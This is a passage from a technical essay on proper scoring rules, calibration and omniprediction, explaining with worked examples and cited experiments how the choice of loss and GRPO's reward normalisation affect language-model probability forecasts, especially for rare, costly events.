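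### Calibration within subgroups

All the guarantees so far are averages over every case with a forecast, so they may not hold for just the cases in which a particular person makes decisions.

Suppose a model forecasts a 0.04 probability of an incident for each of 1,000 changes. Of these, 800 affect a website and have a true probability of 0.02, while 200 affect the payment system and have a true probability of 0.12. The model is calibrated because the expected number of incidents is 40, or 4% of the changes. A payments team that reviews only changes with forecasts above 0.05 would skip every review, and its expected loss would be 2.4 units per change instead of 1. The team would have swap regret on its own changes, although the company as a whole has none.

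The same problem arises if engineers consult the model only about changes that worry them. These changes may be riskier than others with the same forecast, even if the model is well calibrated across all changes.

The Foster–Vohra guarantee covers the payments team if the forecasts are calibrated on the team's own changes. Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a large collection of possibly overlapping groups. The developer must specify the collection in advance, for example as all groups that a simple program can identify from the inputs.

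Small groups limit what the developer can check. In a group of 20 changes, each with a forecast of 0.04, two or more incidents would happen about 19% of the time even if the forecast were correct, so the developer could easily miss a true probability of 0.12. The smallest possible group is a single case, and Zhao and colleagues warn that guarantees for individual cases are usually impossible. A hospital therefore can't use decision calibration to promise any one patient a low expected loss.

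### Omniprediction

People who know something about their cases can follow their own rules, such as "review every change to the payment system". Swap regret doesn't compare the forecasts with such rules, because they use information other than the forecast. Omniprediction, which Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes this comparison. An omnipredictor is a single model with a guarantee for every loss in a whole class: someone who acts on its forecasts does at least as well, up to a small error, as someone who follows the best rule in a chosen benchmark class.

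Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, describe a general recipe with two conditions. The forecasts must be calibrated, and they must also be multiaccurate, which means that the average forecast is correct in the groups of cases that the benchmark rules pick out. The argument has three steps:

1. Because of calibration, the average cost of acting on the forecasts is what the forecasts themselves imply.
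2. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, no benchmark rule could have a lower cost than acting on them.
3. Because of multiaccuracy, the average cost of each benchmark rule is also what the forecasts imply.

So no benchmark rule does better in reality.

The base-rate forecaster fails the second condition. Suppose that all 100 risky changes and none of the 900 routine ones affect the payment system. If every change gets a forecast of 0.03, the estimated cost of reviewing only payment changes is 0.64 per change, slightly more than the 0.60 for reviewing nothing. The actual cost is 0.28. A multiaccuracy test would find the error, because the average forecast for routine changes is 0.03 but their incident rate is 0.01.

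The guarantee holds only against the rules in the benchmark class. If none of them separates risky changes from routine ones, a forecaster that always predicts the base rate can pass.

With many outcomes, the recipe again needs a lot of data because it requires calibration. Lu and colleagues replace calibration with a form of decision calibration, which needs only a polynomial amount of data when each action's loss is linear in the outcomes. This covers people who care only about their average payoff. Risk-averse people usually have curved losses, and for these the general method needs exponentially more data as the number of quantities to predict grows. For some standard families of curved losses from economics, the growth is only polynomial.

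Lu and colleagues also combine omniprediction with swap regret. Under their combined guarantee, applying any benchmark rule to all the changes the company skipped would have lowered its costs by at most a small amount. The same would hold for the changes it reviewed, even if the company applied a different benchmark rule to them.

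## Does it matter which proper rule is used, above all for rare and costly events?

Calibration error and swap regret are averages over many cases, so an event that happens once in a hundred cases adds little to them, even if missing it does great harm. The true probability minimises the expected value of every strictly proper loss, for rare events as for common ones, but the losses differ greatly in how heavily they penalise getting a rare event wrong.

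### A tenfold error that the Brier score barely registers

Suppose an incident now costs the company 200 units, while a review still costs 1. The decision threshold is then 1/200, or 0.005. The table compares two forecasting errors.

| | True probability 0.01, forecast 0.001 | True probability 0.50, forecast 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Excess Brier loss | 0.000081 | 0.01 |
| Excess log loss | 0.0141 | 0.0204 |
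| Action taken | skip the review | review |
| Decision regret | 1 | 0 |

With the forecast of 0.001, the company skips a review that costs 1 unit and accepts an expected loss of 2. The forecast of 0.60 does no harm, because the company would review that change anyway. The Brier score nevertheless penalises the harmless error 123 times as much as the harmful one, while the log loss penalises it only 1.5 times as much.

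The difference arises because the Brier score gives every threshold a weight of 2, while the log loss gives the company's threshold of 0.005 a weight of about 201.

The square-root bound on regret still holds. The forecast is off by 0.009, so regret can be at most 200 × 0.009 = 1.8 units. But because the stakes are so high, the developer would need an average excess Brier loss below 0.00000025 to guarantee an average regret below 0.1 units per change.

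The choice of rule also affects training. If a model forecasts 0.001 for a large group of changes whose true probability is 0.01, correcting the error would lower the group's Brier score by less than 1%, but its log loss by 20%. The Brier score also has a much shallower slope than log loss at very low forecasts, which slows the correction. When training time or model capacity is limited, a developer who uses the Brier score should expect training to reduce other errors first.

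### What the log loss costs in stability

The log loss has no upper limit, so a single event that occurs after a forecast of 0.000001 adds 13.8 to the total. In reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects the size of the update, a few such cases can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Some of these surprises are mistakes in the data. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for an automated system that looks up how forecasting questions turned out. They show that, with such errors, a forecaster can get a better log score by never going below a minimum probability than by reporting the true one. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are wrong and an event has a true probability of 0.0001. The dataset will then show it happening in about 1% of cases. A forecaster who reports 0.0001 has an expected log loss of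 0.093, while one who never goes below 0.01 has an expected log loss of 0.056.

The errors also distort the Brier score, since any proper rule rewards forecasting the probability of the recorded outcome. But the honest forecaster loses only 0.0001 under the Brier score.

Developers can cap the log loss by clipping forecasts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) treats forecasts below 0.001 as 0.001 and those above 0.999 as 0.999, so no forecast can lose more than about 6.9. If an event has a true probability of 0.01, clipping reduces the excess loss of a 0.000001 forecast from 0.082 to 0.014.

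Clipping is the same as giving zero weight to all thresholds below 0.001 or above 0.999. The clipped loss is still proper, but not strictly proper. It still fully penalises the company's forecast of 0.001, and the company's threshold of 0.005 keeps its weight. But if an incident cost 10,000 times as much as a review, the threshold would be 0.0001. The clipped loss would then score forecasts of 0.0009 and 0.00001 the same, even though a change with the first probability needs a review and a change with the second does not.

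### Five proper rewards for one language model

Turtel and colleagues tested whether the choice of scoring rule matters in practice. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to forecast news events in politics, economics, business, science and sports. One question was whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff in February 2026. The model read only summaries of articles published before a cutoff date, reasoned about the question and gave a probability. Its reward depended only on that probability and the outcome.

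The training set had 7,076 questions and the test set had 965. The event happened in 28.5% of the test questions. The training algorithm was a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question (eight in this case) and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

The researchers repeated the training with five strictly proper rewards, keeping the data, number of steps and other settings the same. The rewards were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two members of the Beta family. Beta(2,8) puts most weight on low thresholds, and Beta(8,8) on thresholds near 0.5. For each test question, they sampled five forecasts from each model and scored all of them. The last column of the table gives the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen event that happened above a randomly chosen one that did not.

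| Training reward | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Always forecasting 0.285 would give a Brier score of 0.204 and a log loss of 0.598. Training with any of the five rewards significantly improved the original model's Brier score. The Brier reward improved it by between 0.012 and 0.031 (95% confidence interval). The gap between the models trained on the Brier and log scores is much smaller, at 0.0005.

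The differences in calibration are larger. The model trained with Beta(8,8) had more than twice the ECE of the one trained with the log score.

Training on a rule did not reliably produce the best score on that rule. The log and Brier models each scored best on their own rule, but the Brier model also had the best spherical and Beta(8,8) scores. The model trained on Beta(8,8) had the worst Beta(8,8) score of the five. When the researchers used only one forecast per question, the spherical and Beta(2,8) models scored best on their own rules, so some of these rankings are probably due to chance.

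Turtel and colleagues also used a statistical model to estimate why the Brier scores improved. It separates bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), information (differences between forecasts that match differences in outcomes) and noise (differences that don't). The table shows how much each contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the original model's Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

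| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

The log and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement, about 10%, but in different ways. The log model's forecasts were less noisy, which helps someone who acts on a single forecast. The Brier model's forecasts were more informative, which is more useful to someone who can average out the noise across several forecasts. Taking the median of five forecasts lowered the Brier model's score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 and the log model's from 0.1653 to 0.1627.

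The main comparison used only one training run per reward. When the researchers repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds each, the log models now had a slightly better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), and the two groups now ranked events equally well. The log models still had a lower average ECE (0.043 against 0.066), and the difference in information and noise also remained.

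All these results come from one model and one dataset, and the researchers did not tune the training settings for each reward. Average answer length also ranged from 363 tokens with the spherical reward to 2,692 with Beta(8,8), so the trained models did not use equal amounts of computation.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare events. More than a quarter of the events happened, and the averages don't show how the models did on the least likely ones. In theory, the log reward has its greatest advantage at very low probabilities, but clipping removes part of that advantage.

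### Matching the loss to the task

Buja and colleagues tailored a loss by concentrating its weight around one threshold. Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring Strictly Proper Scoring Rules for Downstream Tasks*, instead derive the weights from the task itself, in their case estimating the average effect of a treatment that was not randomly assigned.

A standard method, inverse probability weighting, first estimates each person's probability of getting the treatment. It then weights each treated person by one divided by that probability, so that people who rarely get the treatment are properly represented. If someone's true probability is 0.01, their weight should be 100. An estimate of 0.001 would raise it to 1,000, and this one person could dominate the result. The method is very sensitive to this kind of error, which barely affects the Brier score.

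The derivation has three steps:

1. Find an upper bound on the error of the final estimate, written as an average over people of a penalty that depends on the true probability and the forecast.
2. Compute the penalty's curvature at the point where the forecast equals the true probability. This measures how much damage a small error does there.
3. Use that curvature as the threshold weight w, and obtain the loss from the usual integrals.

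For inverse probability weighting, the result is

w(p) = 2/p² + 2/(1 − p)² + 2/p³ + 2/(1 − p)³.

The new loss is still strictly proper, but it penalizes a small error of a given size about 42,000 times as much at a probability of 0.01 as at 0.5. That ratio is 25 under the log loss and 1 under the Brier score.

Such a steep loss can make training unstable. With the usual logistic output, when an event forecast at 0.001 occurs, the slope is about 2 million, compared with 1 under the log loss. Plaud and colleagues replace the logistic function with another S-shaped curve, chosen to cancel the weight so that the slope is again p − y.

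They tested the loss on data that combines real features of people with simulated outcomes, so the true effect is known. On a benchmark with 4,802 people and 58 features, they compared it with the log loss in 96 combinations of simulated scenario and estimation method. The new loss gave smaller errors in 95 combinations with a neural network and in 62 with boosted decision trees. The gains were largest when many true probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

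This is good evidence for tailoring the loss when the task is known. But the loss matches the task only when forecasting errors are small, and Plaud and colleagues have no guarantee for large errors.

The recipe also doesn't work directly for a company with a single threshold. It requires every small error to cause some loss, but the company loses nothing until the forecast crosses the threshold. If the company's costs are uncertain, the threshold is uncertain too, and averaging over the possible thresholds gives a smooth loss. *Aligning Training Loss to Evaluation Metrics in Deep Learning* (Komisarenko, 2026) uses this approach. If a Beta distribution describes the uncertainty, the expected cost is a loss from the Beta family, so a developer can train on it directly.

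Komisarenko's experiments tested 63 candidate losses on image classifiers under 99 assumptions about costs, and this exact match rarely gave the best results. The best general choice was Beta(25,25), which puts nearly all its weight near 0.5. After temperature scaling, networks trained with it even had a better log loss than networks trained on the log loss. Their average rank among four training losses over nine datasets was 1.7, compared with 3.4 for networks trained on the log loss.

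Beta(25,25) did not do well when the two kinds of mistake had extremely different costs. This is to be expected, because the rule gives a threshold of 0.005 about 10⁻⁴¹ times the weight of a threshold of 0.5. A company worried about rare, costly incidents should therefore be wary of a loss that does best on average over other cost assumptions.

Some users can't write down their costs but can observe the results of their decisions. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025) learn the weights from such results in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*. Their example is a seafood distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy. They start with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to the event "demand is at most x" and adds up the scores for every x. A neural network then learns which levels of demand matter most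 for profit.

The researchers measured how well each score's ranking of the forecasts agreed with the ranking by profit, on a scale from −1 to 1. On test data, the agreement rose from −0.22 to 0.70 in one part of the dataset and from 0.51 to 0.79 in another.

To keep the score proper, they allowed the network only to apply the same one-to-one transformation to the forecast and the outcome, and to shift the score or multiply it by a positive constant. They used the learned score to evaluate forecasts and left training on it for future work. The method also needs enough past decisions with known results, which a company will rarely have for incidents that almost never happen.

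### Keeping costs out of the training loss

Gans (2026) argues for the opposite approach in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. The developer should train with a strictly proper loss that ignores the user's costs, and the user should then account for them when setting the decision threshold.

The criticism applies mainly to the common shortcut of multiplying the loss for the costlier mistake. The company could multiply the log loss by 199 whenever an incident happens, since a miss costs 199 times as much as a false alarm. The weighted loss is not proper, because the best forecast under it is 0.5 when the true probability is 0.005. The company would therefore review changes with forecasts above 0.5. If the model learned everything it could from the data, these would be the same changes the company would review using honest probabilities and a threshold of 0.005.

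Gans assumes instead that limited data, computing power and model size constrain learning. Training then balances the gain from more informative forecasts against the resources needed to learn them. The gain depends on the curvature of H, the lowest expected loss at each true probability. If including the user's costs makes H flatter, the model learns less, and its forecasts move closer to the base rate.

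For example, suppose that half of the changes have a true probability of 0.001 and the other half 0.008. A company that can tell the two groups apart reviews only the riskier half and pays 0.6 units per change. A model that learns less might separate them so poorly that its calibrated forecasts are 0.0041 and 0.0049. Both are below the review threshold of 0.005, so the company reviews nothing and pays 0.9, and changing the threshold can't recover the information that the model failed to learn.

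Whatever their costs, people who use forecasts optimally can't do better with less informative ones. Gans therefore concludes that training without the user's costs is at least as good for every decision maker as training with them. The proof also assumes that one of the two trained models is at least as informative as the other in every respect.

The condition that H becomes flatter is strong, and whether it holds depends on the scale of the loss. With weights of 199 for incidents and 1 for everything else, H is about 100 times more curved at 0.005 than under the ordinary log loss, so the incentive to learn is stronger. If the developer divides both weights by 199, H is only half as curved as under the log loss. Gans accepts that the conclusion can fail when either weight is above 1, as happens when a developer simply increases the weight of incidents.

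The argument also implies a ranking of strictly proper losses. H is more curved for the log loss than for the Brier score at every probability, so the log loss should produce more informative forecasts if neither loss is rescaled and learning costs are the same. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, however, the Brier reward led to more information in both the main comparison and the repeated runs. The experiment isn't a clean test, because Gans's model doesn't describe the random sampling of reinforcement learning, but it is a reason not to rely on the theoretical ranking to predict the results of training.

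Gans also describes when including costs in training can be better. Using a probability takes effort, and some people ignore or misuse it. In one study, radiologists often overrode confident AI forecasts with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the forecasts were well calibrated. Users are better off with a simpler output if it saves them more effort than the lost information is worth.

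The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Plaud and colleagues keep their loss strictly proper, so it trains the model toward the true probability, and anyone can apply their own threshold to the forecast. Weighting the loss for incidents by 199 trains the model toward a different number, although a developer who knows the weights can convert the forecasts back.

A general loss such as the log loss is safer when many people with different or changing costs will use a forecast. If the forecast is for one known, stable task that depends on a particular range of probabilities, a tailored strictly proper loss can be better, as it was for treatment effects. With a threshold of 0.005, both are reasons to use a loss that, unlike the Brier score, puts substantial weight on low probabilities. But matched losses had mixed results in the experiments, so the developer should compare the candidates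 on held-out cases using the company's actual costs.

### Finding the better forecaster of rare events

A test that averages scores over rare and common events can rank the wrong forecaster higher. Paleka and colleagues describe a benchmark with 50 questions that each have a 50% chance of a "yes" and 50 questions about rare events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 0.5 on the other questions. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but gets a better average score because it lowers the Brier score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15.

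| | Perfect on rare events | Better on even-odds questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, rare events | 0 | 0.0475 |
| Brier score, even-odds questions | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average Brier score | 0.125 | 0.099 |
| Average cost with review at 1 and loss at 200 | 0.525 | 1 |

In our example, the forecaster with the worse Brier score is much more valuable to the company. If the company followed the other forecaster, it would review every case, because even the rare events have a forecast of 0.05, well above the threshold of 0.005. The perfect forecasts avoid 95% of the reviews for rare events.

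Under the log loss, the gap between the two forecasters is smaller, but the second still scores better. If the second forecaster's calibrated forecasts on the even-odds questions are about 0.18 and 0.82, the average log loss is 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. Reporting the scores separately for rare and common events would show how the two differ.

ECE can be even more misleading. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them 1% has a perfect ECE of zero. Another gives 10% to five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to everyone else. This second forecaster has a slightly worse ECE, about 0.01, but is clearly more useful, and does better on both proper scores, by 14% on the Brier score and 43% on the log loss. They recommend reporting calibration and both scores, and checking whether a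 forecaster that does better on all three could also make money in prediction markets.

Even with the right measure, it takes many cases to tell small probabilities apart. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a group of changes has an incident probability of 0.001 or 0.01. If 299 changes pass without an incident, the analyst can reject 0.01 at the 5% level. But a single incident would be weak evidence against 0.001, because about a quarter of samples that size would have at least one incident even if the probability were 0.001. To keep the chance of choosing the wrong probability below 5% whichever one is true, the analyst needs about 630 changes and should choose 0.01 if there are three or more incidents.

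The choice of score affects this test. With 628 changes, the forecast of 0.01 gets the better log loss if there are at least three incidents, but it needs at least four to get the better Brier score. If the true probability is 0.01, the Brier score ranks the wrong forecaster first 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the log loss. If the true probability is 0.001, the Brier score is less likely than the log loss to rank the wrong forecaster first, but the company would consider that error less serious because unnecessary reviews are cheap.

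The number of cases needed grows as the probabilities fall. Telling a probability of 0.0001 from 0.001 takes about 6,300 cases, and telling 0.001 from 0.002 takes about 16,000. Only questions about events this unlikely count, so a benchmark in which they make up 5% of the questions would need 20 times as many questions in total.

Comparing costs directly has the same problem. If the true probability is 0.01, skipping reviews costs the company an extra 1 unit per change on average, but the cost of an unreviewed change has a standard deviation of about 20. It would take roughly 1,600 changes for the average extra cost to be twice its standard error.

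### Tails that no proper score can detect

Incidents also differ in cost, and a few extreme ones may account for much of the total. Proper scores such as CRPS can evaluate a forecast that gives a probability distribution for an incident's cost. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that such a forecast can have almost the best possible expected score and still be completely wrong about the tail, the part of the distribution that describes extreme outcomes.

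Let G be the true distribution and F another one with a much heavier tail, so that extreme costs are far more likely. A forecaster reports a mixture that gives F a small weight λ and G the weight 1 − λ. Brehmer and Strokorb show that, for any proper score with finite expected values, the excess loss is at most

λ/(1 − λ) × (the excess loss of forecasting G when F is true).

The second factor doesn't depend on λ, so the excess loss approaches zero as λ does. But however small λ is, F dominates the mixture at high enough costs, so the mixture has F's heavy tail. A forecast can therefore have an arbitrarily small excess loss and still get the tail wrong. Proper scores that give extra weight to large costs have the same problem, because the proof covers every proper score.

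A forecaster can't solve this by reporting only a number that describes the tail, such as the tail index, which measures how slowly the probability of extreme outcomes falls. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that no scoring function has its lowest expected value only at the true tail index. A mixture has the index of its heavier-tailed part, so the index jumps as soon as that part's weight, λ, is above zero. The expected score changes gradually with λ, so it can't match this jump.

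The theorem concerns the tail's behaviour at arbitrarily high costs, but any strictly proper loss can score a yes-or-no forecast of whether an incident will cost more than a fixed amount, such as 1,000 units. A company with enough data can therefore test forecasts at the cost levels that matter. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) warns that this can take large samples even when a suitable score exists.

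The problem arises in practice before the mathematical limit is reached. Suppose an incident usually costs 100 units, but one in 100,000 costs 10 million. The average cost is then about 200. A forecaster who puts the chance of the disaster at one in 10 million would estimate the average at 101, about half the true value. Yet the forecast's excess log loss is only 0.000036, and its excess Brier loss is about one ten-billionth.

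## Can the training algorithm change which probability is rewarded?

A strictly proper reward favours the true probability only if the training algorithm preserves the differences between rewards. Reinforcement learning algorithms often rescale rewards before using them. One common method, dividing by a standard deviation, favours overconfident forecasts over honest ones.

### From a score to an update

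A language model that reasons before it forecasts can give different answers to the same question, because it samples a new chain of reasoning each time. It may forecast 0.6 on one attempt and 0.8 on the next. Reinforcement learning makes the attempts that scored well more likely.

GRPO, which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematics problems, compares attempts at the same question. The model writes G answers, each ending in a forecast. Once the outcome is known, answer i gets a reward rᵢ, such as minus its Brier score. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage:

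Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + ε).

Here r̄ is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of those rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of the tokens in an answer if its advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, in proportion to the advantage.

Subtracting the average reward does no harm. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that it leaves the direction of the expected update unchanged and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the number of answers averaged. The size shrinks slightly because the average includes each answer's own reward.

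### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks propriety

The problem is clearest with two answers per group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that dividing by the group's standard deviation then preserves only which answer scored better. The better answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the gap between their scores.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the two forecasts are 0.70 and 0.99. Under the Brier score, the 0.99 forecast is worse on average, because it gains 0.09 over the other when the event happens but loses 0.49 when it doesn't. The division discards the size of that loss, and since the 0.99 forecast scores better 70% of the time, it gets an average advantage of 0.4.

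Larger groups have the same problem. The table shows a group with forecasts of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for the same event.

| Forecast | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it doesn't | Average advantage without division | Average advantage with division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.003 | −0.54 |
| 0.7 (true) | −0.09 | −0.49 | +0.007 | +0.11 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.003 | +0.43 |

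Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes which forecast has the highest average advantage, from the true probability to 0.8. The standard deviation is 0.049 if the event happens and 0.114 if it doesn't, so the division shrinks the advantages more when the event doesn't happen. This gives the less likely outcome less influence on the average.

Ye and colleagues calculate the forecast that training then favours. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens and σ₀ when it doesn't. For large groups, and ignoring ε, the update points towards

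(q/σ₁) / (q/σ₁ + (1 − q)/σ₀)

instead of q. If q is 0.7 and σ₀ is twice σ₁, this tilted target is 0.7/(0.7 + 0.15), or about 0.82.

The target then moves away as the model approaches it. When forecasts cluster tightly around a value m, the slopes of any smooth, strictly proper loss imply that σ₀/σ₁ is m/(1 − m). Once the forecasts reach 0.82, the ratio is about 4.7 and the target is 0.92. The forecasts keep rising towards 1, or fall towards 0 if the event's true probability is below 0.5. Switching from the Brier score to the log loss doesn't prevent this, and absolute error has the same effect.

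For a software change with a true probability of 0.10, forecasts clustered around 0.10 give a target of about 0.012. The company with a threshold of 0.05 would then wrongly skip the review.

The distortion disappears if σ₁ and σ₀ are equal, for example when the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It also disappears when the answer is certain, because q is then 0 or 1 and reweighting can't change it. Mathematics problems with a single correct answer therefore don't reveal the fault.

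With more than two outcomes, the target can also be too flat or favour the wrong outcome. Ye and colleagues prove that the target is too sharp if less likely outcomes have larger standard deviations. They caution that the target changes as the model changes, so the formula gives the direction of the next update, not the final forecast.

### Two experiments with random outcomes

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) identified this bias for yes-or-no events and tested it in two experiments that used the log score as the reward.

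The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, and each category had its own randomly chosen probability of a "yes". In place of a language model, it used a table of adjustable probabilities for picking one of 99 forecasts between 0.01 and 0.99. With standard GRPO, this model learned to forecast 0.01 for every category with a true probability below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above.

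The second used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and real laboratory data. Biologists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes in human cells. The model estimated the probability that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity, and the researchers tested it on genes left out of training.

They also tried two other algorithms, neither of which divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others in its group, and PPO compares it with a learned estimate of the expected reward.

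| Algorithm | ECE, artificial data | Accuracy, artificial data | ECE, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly changes because it depends only on whether a forecast is above or below 0.5. The division pushes forecasts away from 0.5 but not across it. A developer who checked only accuracy would see no difference between a forecast of 0.55 and one of 0.99.

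For a company with a threshold of 0.05, using the forecasts from standard GRPO can be more expensive than reviewing every software change. Suppose the changes had true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, like the categories in the first experiment. With these forecasts, the company would skip the review for every change with a true probability below 0.5, and its average cost would be 3 units per change. Reviewing everything would cost 1 unit per change, and using the true probabilities would cost 0.98.

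Measuring the average reward on held-out questions can reveal the fault. In the CRISPR experiment, this average began to fall early under standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec kept training to see where the forecasts would end up. A developer who stopped when the reward fell would probably have got a less overconfident model.

### AlphaBet: an agent that looks for its own evidence

Ye and colleagues tested the same change in a more realistic setting. Their system, AlphaBet, trains the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news, read articles, run calculations and then give a probability for each possible outcome of an event. The training set had 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The agent forecast each event on several dates and could use only articles published by that date. Each forecast got its own Brier reward once the event resolved.

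The researchers split the agent's excess loss into two parts. Let q be the true probability given all the available articles, h the true probability given only what the agent found, and p its forecast. Then, on average,

D(q, p) = D(q, h) + D(h, p).

The first term on the right is the information gap and the second is the reporting gap. For example, if the agent never looks up which software changes are the 900 routine ones and which are the 100 risky ones, h is 0.03 for every change, and the information gap is 0.0036 under the Brier score. If the agent reports 0.05, the reporting gap adds 0.0004. The reward can reduce either gap, because better searches improve the score and so do better reports.

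The next table gives Brier scores on two sets of events from March to May 2026. The scores use Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2.

| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.771 | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| AlphaBet, one training date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| AlphaBet, several training dates | 0.626 | 0.528 |
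| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.497 |

The outcome the agent rated most likely was also correct more often, 50.5% of the time on Forecast-Dojo compared with 41.6% before training. The agent still did worse than the prediction market, with an average log loss 0.40 higher.

To separate the two gaps, Ye and colleagues gave fixed sets of articles to models that couldn't search. Replacing the untrained model's articles with AlphaBet's improved the Brier score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on which model read them. Having AlphaBet read the articles instead of the untrained model improved the score by about 0.06. Most of the measured gain therefore came from better reporting, which is the part that division by the standard deviation distorts.

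The researchers then trained pairs of models that differed only in whether GRPO divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the results on 3,188 forecasts, with invalid answers given the worst possible score.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log loss | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | yes | 0.763 | 2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | no | 0.673 | 1.515 | 3 |
| Log | yes | 0.779 | 2.127 | 10 |
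| Log | no | 0.687 | 1.542 | 13 |

Invalid answers account for roughly half of the difference in Brier score with the Brier reward, but almost none of it with the log reward. With the log reward, the model trained with division ended up worse than the untrained model's 0.731. On the questions that both models in a pair answered validly, both scores were still significantly worse with division, while accuracy did not differ significantly. Division mostly worsened reliability, the calibration term in Murphy's split, because the forecasts were too extreme.

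The theory assumes that all the answers in a group rest on the same evidence, but in this experiment AlphaBet can find different articles on different attempts at the same question. The results suggest that the bias persists even when the evidence differs.

### Other changes that move the optimum

Many developers add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the best policy then shifts probability towards answers with high rewards, multiplying the original probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

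Suppose the original model's forecasts for a particular change are normally distributed around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the true probability is 0.10. With a Brier reward, the average forecast at the optimum is 0.14 when β = 0.005 and 0.11 when β = 0.001. A weak penalty may therefore do little harm, and Bereket and Leskovec got good calibration on the CRISPR data with a coefficient of 0.001. Turtel and colleagues left out both the penalty and the division when they compared five rewards, to preserve the scoring rules' incentives.

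An extra reward for moderate forecasts can do more damage. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent to state its probability p of completing a task. One version of the training added 0.1 × 4p(1 − p) to the Brier reward to keep forecasts away from 0 and 1. If the true probability is q, the forecast that maximizes the expected reward is then (q + 0.2)/1.4, which is 0.14 for an impossible event and 0.86 for a certain one. A forecaster at this optimum would never go below 0.14, so the company with a threshold of 0.05 would review every change.

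Penalties for badly formatted answers are safer. Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change the best achievable forecasting score, provided that some optimal forecaster can always follow the format. The penalties still affect individual updates. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, one invalid answer can greatly increase that standard deviation and so shrink the differences between the valid forecasts' advantages.

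A lower limit on probabilities can also make a log reward improper. Ye and colleagues' log reward treats the probability given to the actual outcome as at least 0.001. If an event's true probability is 0.0005, a forecast of 0 gets the same reward as a forecast of 0.0005 when the event happens and a slightly higher one when it doesn't. The clipping that Turtel and colleagues used avoids this because it caps the probability given to the actual outcome at 0.999, so the forecast of 0 no longer gets a higher reward.

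### A simple fix, with some costs

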